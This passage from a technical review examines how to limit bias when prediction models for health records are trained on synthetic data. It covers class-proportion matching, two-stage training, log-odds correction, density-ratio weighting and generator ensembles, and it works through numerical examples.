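They also compared how often the model flagged patients in different groups, treating equal rates as ideal. On this measure, copying patients from minority groups worked better when there were fewer real samples. Equal rates are a questionable target when the groups' real risks differ. If 10% of one group and 20% of another die, a generator that evens out the two rates distorts the data by design, and the resulting predictions will be wrong for at least one group. A model can catch more deaths just by flagging more people, so the share of deaths caught means little without the number of false alarms.

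### Keeping real records in the training set

Language models trained on all earlier data, real and generated, avoid most of the damage caused by replacing real data with generated data. The evidence on mixing real and synthetic data is less consistent for health records. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), which describes a generator that preserves patients' timelines, reports modest gains on all four prediction tasks when synthetic patients were added to real ones. Training on synthetic patients alone worked about as well as training on real ones for two of the tasks. But in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, adding synthetic records slightly lowered the AUROC for nearly every generator. That benchmark removed all timing from the records, which may explain the difference.

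The gains from synthetic data look largest where there is little real data. In *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026), a language model predicted billing codes from clinical notes. Its F1 score, averaged over codes, was 0.023 before any training on the task, 0.024 after training on 100 real notes, and 0.103 after training on those plus synthetic notes. A score of 0.103 is very poor. The comparison also did not include training on synthetic notes alone, so it does not show how much the real notes contributed.

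*Fine-Tuned Small Language Model for Synthetic Clinical Data Generation* (2026) also reports that synthetic vital signs improved an LSTM in every scenario tested, though the generator sometimes produced unrealistic records when it went beyond its training data. *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) proposes counting the synthetic records that are outliers relative to the original sample, as a measure of added variety. A high count could mean useful variety or errors, so the measure needs to be paired with a test on real patient data.

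### Matching the class proportions

A model trained on both real and synthetic records may use whether a record is synthetic as a shortcut for predicting its class. Putting some synthetic records in every class does not remove this risk unless their share is the same in each class. The table compares three ways of adding 900 synthetic patients to the earlier hospital example, where the generator spaces all visits evenly and the true risk is 9% for everyone.

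| Synthetic patients added | Learned risk, evenly spaced visits | Learned risk, other visits |
|---|---|---|
| 900 with the disease | 98% | 9% |
| 450 with, 450 without | 49% | 9% |
| 82 with, 818 without (the real proportions) | 9% | 9% |

If the synthetic data has equal numbers in each class, half of the synthetic patients have the disease but only 9% of the real ones do, so whether a patient is real or synthetic still predicts the label. Researchers who want balanced classes can instead keep the real proportions in the synthetic data and count every patient with the disease ten times, whether real or synthetic. Balancing then multiplies the predicted odds for every patient by the same factor, which is easy to correct.

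This remedy removes only part of the error if the artefact is more common in one class than in another. If the generator spaced visits evenly for all its patients with the disease but only half of those without it, the model would learn a risk of 16% for evenly spaced visits and 7% for others. The remaining error is much smaller than the original one.

### Synthetic records first, real records last

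Training in two stages also prevents the shortcut, because each stage uses only synthetic or only real records. *From Fake to Real* (2023) describes this method for images. A network first trains on synthetic images with equal numbers from each group, then on real images. The second stage corrects errors from the generator, but it can also reintroduce the real data's biases.

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) tested two-stage training on chest X-rays, first on 565,000 synthetic images and then on real ones. With fewer than 10,000 real images, the two-stage model matched or beat a model trained on all 66,000 real images. With 30,000 or more, it also beat a model trained on all the synthetic and real images mixed together.

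Whether two-stage training helps also depends on the synthetic data used in the first stage. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared a synthetic set balanced across demographic groups with one that copied the real data's uneven mix. However many real images the second stage used, models that started on the balanced set beat a model trained only on real images, and models that started on the uneven set did worse than that model.

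These experiments used images, but the theory by Li and Zou described earlier supports the same order of training for linear models. The second stage corrects an error more fully when more real patients have the relevant history, so errors for rare histories are the most likely to remain. As a rough model, suppose the true risk is 15%, but the first stage leaves a prediction of 30% that carries as much weight as 50 real patients. The prediction falls to 15.7% after 1,000 real patients with this history, but only to 27.5% after 10.

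### Correcting the outcome rate

If a generator or a researcher has changed only the proportion of patients with the outcome, one subtraction repairs the predictions. In the earlier example, where balancing multiplied everyone's odds by 19, the correction is to subtract ln 19, or 2.94, from each predicted log-odds:

corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds − ln k

A predicted risk of 68% has odds of 19 to 9 and a log-odds of 0.75. Subtracting 2.94 gives −2.20, which corresponds to the true risk of 10%.

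The correction needs the real prevalence among the patients who will use the model. If the true prevalence is 5% but the researcher believes it is 10%, k comes out as 9 instead of 19, and the corrected risk is 19%.

The correction also assumes that the model's predictions shifted by the full amount the formula gives. In Andersen and colleagues' comparison, SMOTE shifted one model's predictions of death within 48 hours by about 0.36 on the log-odds scale, while the formula gives 3.03. Subtracting 3.03 from the log-odds of that model's predictions would turn a true risk of 10% into a predicted risk of 0.8%.

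Researchers with some real patients can avoid both problems by choosing the shift that makes the average prediction match the observed outcome rate. With 500 real patients, 25 of whom have the outcome, the estimated shift is typically off by about 0.2, so a true risk of 10% would be predicted as between about 8% and 12%. Neither version of the correction changes the ranking of patients, so neither can fix a wrong link between a patient's history and outcome.

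### Weighting records by the density ratio

Weighting can in principle correct any distortion among the records that the generator does produce. Each synthetic record counts in training in proportion to its density ratio, p_r / p_s, so a record that appears at half its real frequency counts twice.

As described earlier, a classifier that separates real records from synthetic ones can estimate the ratio. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier gives each record a probability D = p_r / (p_r + p_s) of being real, so

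weight = D / (1 − D) = p_r / p_s

If the synthetic and real sets differ in size, the correct weight is D / (1 − D) multiplied by the number of synthetic records divided by the number of real ones. With 10,000 synthetic and 1,000 real records, a record that makes up the same share of both sets gets D = 1/11. Then D / (1 − D) is 0.1, and multiplying by 10 gives the correct weight of 1.

The classifier's input has to include the outcome as well as the history. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 real patients with a certain history develop kidney disease, but only 15 of 100 synthetic ones do. The right weights are 30/15 = 2 for synthetic patients with the disease and 70/85 ≈ 0.82 for those without. The 15 patients then count as 30 and the 85 as 70, so the model learns a risk of 30%. A classifier given only histories would assign all 100 patients the same weight, and the model would learn a risk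 of 15%.

Weighting increases random error, because a few heavily weighted records dominate the training. The usual measure of the cost is the *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose half of 1,000 records have a weight of 0.25 and the other half have a weight of 1.75. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. The weighted records are as informative as 640 unweighted ones.

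*Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters with more than 1,600 classes and only 20 examples of each. The paper added images from a GAN and measured a classifier's accuracy on real characters.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real | 66.0% |
| Synthetic | 44.3% |
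| Synthetic, weighted | 44.8% |
| Real and synthetic | 66.0% |
| Real and synthetic, weighted | 68.2% |

Weighting made the synthetic images useful as an addition to real ones, but it barely helped when they were the only training data. This suggests that most of the GAN's errors were failures to generate some kinds of image at all, which weighting cannot correct.

Weighting also fails when a classifier can spot synthetic records by some harmless artefact. D is then close to 0 for all of them, and the weights reflect the artefact instead of the content. Grover and colleagues found good images with very low weights, possibly because of a small blurry speck. They suggest setting a minimum weight or raising each weight to a power below 1. Taking the square roots of the weights in the example above raises the effective sample size from 640 to 831, but corrects only part of the distortion.

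### Why weights are harder to use for sequences

A sequence's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can become extreme. For the two-state patient, each day without a change has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and each change has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The effective sample size shrinks by a factor of 1.0625 per day. For 1,000 synthetic histories, it falls to about 545 after 10 days and about 2 after 100 days.

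Grover and colleagues used a learned simulator to predict the total reward that three simulated robots would earn over 100 steps. For one robot, the true reward was 242, the simulator's sequences gave an estimate of 204, and weighting those sequences raised the estimate to 218. The weighted estimates were closer to the truth for all three robots but still clearly wrong, and for two of the robots they varied much more than the unweighted estimates. Weighting only the first 80 steps reduced the variation for the robot in this example but not for the other two.

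### Weights from the data's publisher

Someone who receives only synthetic records cannot train the classifier, but the publisher can train it and release a weight with each record. The weights reveal something about the real patients, so they need privacy protection too. *Mitigating Statistical Bias within Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Ghalebikesabi, Wilde and colleagues, 2021) tests classifiers with added noise. For GANs, it also tests reusing the half of the model that separates real from synthetic records. The privacy loss from training that half has already been counted, so reusing it adds none.

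They report that weighting mostly improved the results, but their main AUROC comparison, on two small datasets, is mixed. The private weights raised AUROC in 12 of 22 cases and lowered it in 10, and many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. Weights from the GAN itself raised AUROC in all four cases where they were available. When the synthetic data were already close to the real data, the random error that weighting added could exceed the bias it removed.

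The paper's formula for sets of unequal size also has the size factor inverted. The error made no difference in experiments with sets of equal size, but anyone who uses the formula for unequal sets should correct it.

### Averaging over several generators

Two generators trained on the same real data from different random starting points will make partly different mistakes. Van Breugel and colleagues use this in their deep generative ensemble. They train several generators, produce one dataset from each, train a separate prediction model on each dataset, and average the models' predictions.

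They tested it with CTGAN on six tabular datasets, including prostate cancer and Covid-19 records, but no sequence data. The table gives the average AUROC on real test cases.

| Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real records | 0.927 |
| One synthetic dataset, one model | 0.889 |
| One synthetic dataset, several models averaged | 0.897 |
| 20 synthetic datasets pooled | 0.912 |
| 5 datasets, one model each, averaged | 0.920 |
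| 10 datasets, one model each, averaged | 0.926 |
| 20 datasets, one model each, averaged | 0.929 |

Averaging several models trained on the same dataset helped only a little, so most of the gain came from using different generators. On the Covid-19 data, a model trained on one synthetic dataset did worse than a model trained on real data for most small groups, but the ensemble of 20 did better than the real-data model for all of them. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute the ensemble's result to the larger amount of synthetic data, which can smooth out chance patterns in a small real sample.

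Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias-Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, worked out what averaging can and cannot remove. For m datasets from independently trained generators, the expected squared error of a prediction is

(V_model + V_gen) / m + V_real + (B_gen + B_model)² + noise

V_model is the variation from training on one particular synthetic sample, and V_gen is the variation between generators that learned from the same real data. V_real is the variation from which patients were in the source data. B_gen is the generators' average bias, and B_model is the prediction model's own bias. Only V_model and V_gen shrink as m grows.

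Suppose the true risk for a history is 30%. If three generators estimate it at 24%, 33% and 36%, the average is 31%, which is closer to the true risk than any single estimate. If they share an error and all estimate about 15%, the average is also about 15%, and adding more generators of the same kind will not help.

The formula also shows how many datasets are worth generating. Using m datasets gives 1 − 1/m of the possible benefit, so two give 50% and ten give 90%. Van Breugel and colleagues' results follow this fairly well, even though the formula is for squared error and they measured AUROC. Ten datasets gave 93% of the improvement that 20 did, compared with the 95% implied by the formula.

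Two synthetic datasets and a real test set are enough to estimate the lowest error that adding datasets can reach, because the greatest possible gain is twice the gain from the second dataset. If the squared error is 0.120 with one dataset and 0.115 with two, adding more can lower it only to about 0.110. Models that change a lot with their training data, such as deep decision trees, benefit most from additional datasets.

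Privacy protection makes ensembles less effective. If ten generators have to share one privacy budget, each gets a tenth of it, and the typical noise in a count becomes ten times larger. Räisä and Honkela describe an alternative in which the publisher adds noise once to a summary of the real data and generates all the datasets from that summary. Averaging can't remove this noise, because every dataset contains the same errors.

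### Remedies without real records

A user who has only synthetic records cannot finish training on real data or estimate density ratios. They can still check records against rules, since a program can find a man with a pregnancy code without any real data. If every training record is synthetic, the model can't use whether a record is real or synthetic as a shortcut, but it can still use an artefact that differs between classes.

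Users can correct the outcome rate with published statistics, ideally for each age group and sex separately. If 4% of synthetic women in their fifties have a disease and national figures put the rate at 2%, the user can subtract 0.71 from the predicted log-odds for women of that age. This makes the group's average predicted risk about right, but it doesn't help if the generator has linked the disease to the wrong histories.

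The other options depend on the publisher. If the publisher releases datasets from several generators, they should be in separate files, because users cannot train a model on each dataset if they are merged. Publishers can also release weights. If the publisher is willing to run a finished model on the real patients, it could return a single number, the shift that makes the average prediction correct. This would correct the overall level of risk while revealing very little about any patient. Finishing the model's training on the real records would correct more, but the trained model could leak information about the people in them.
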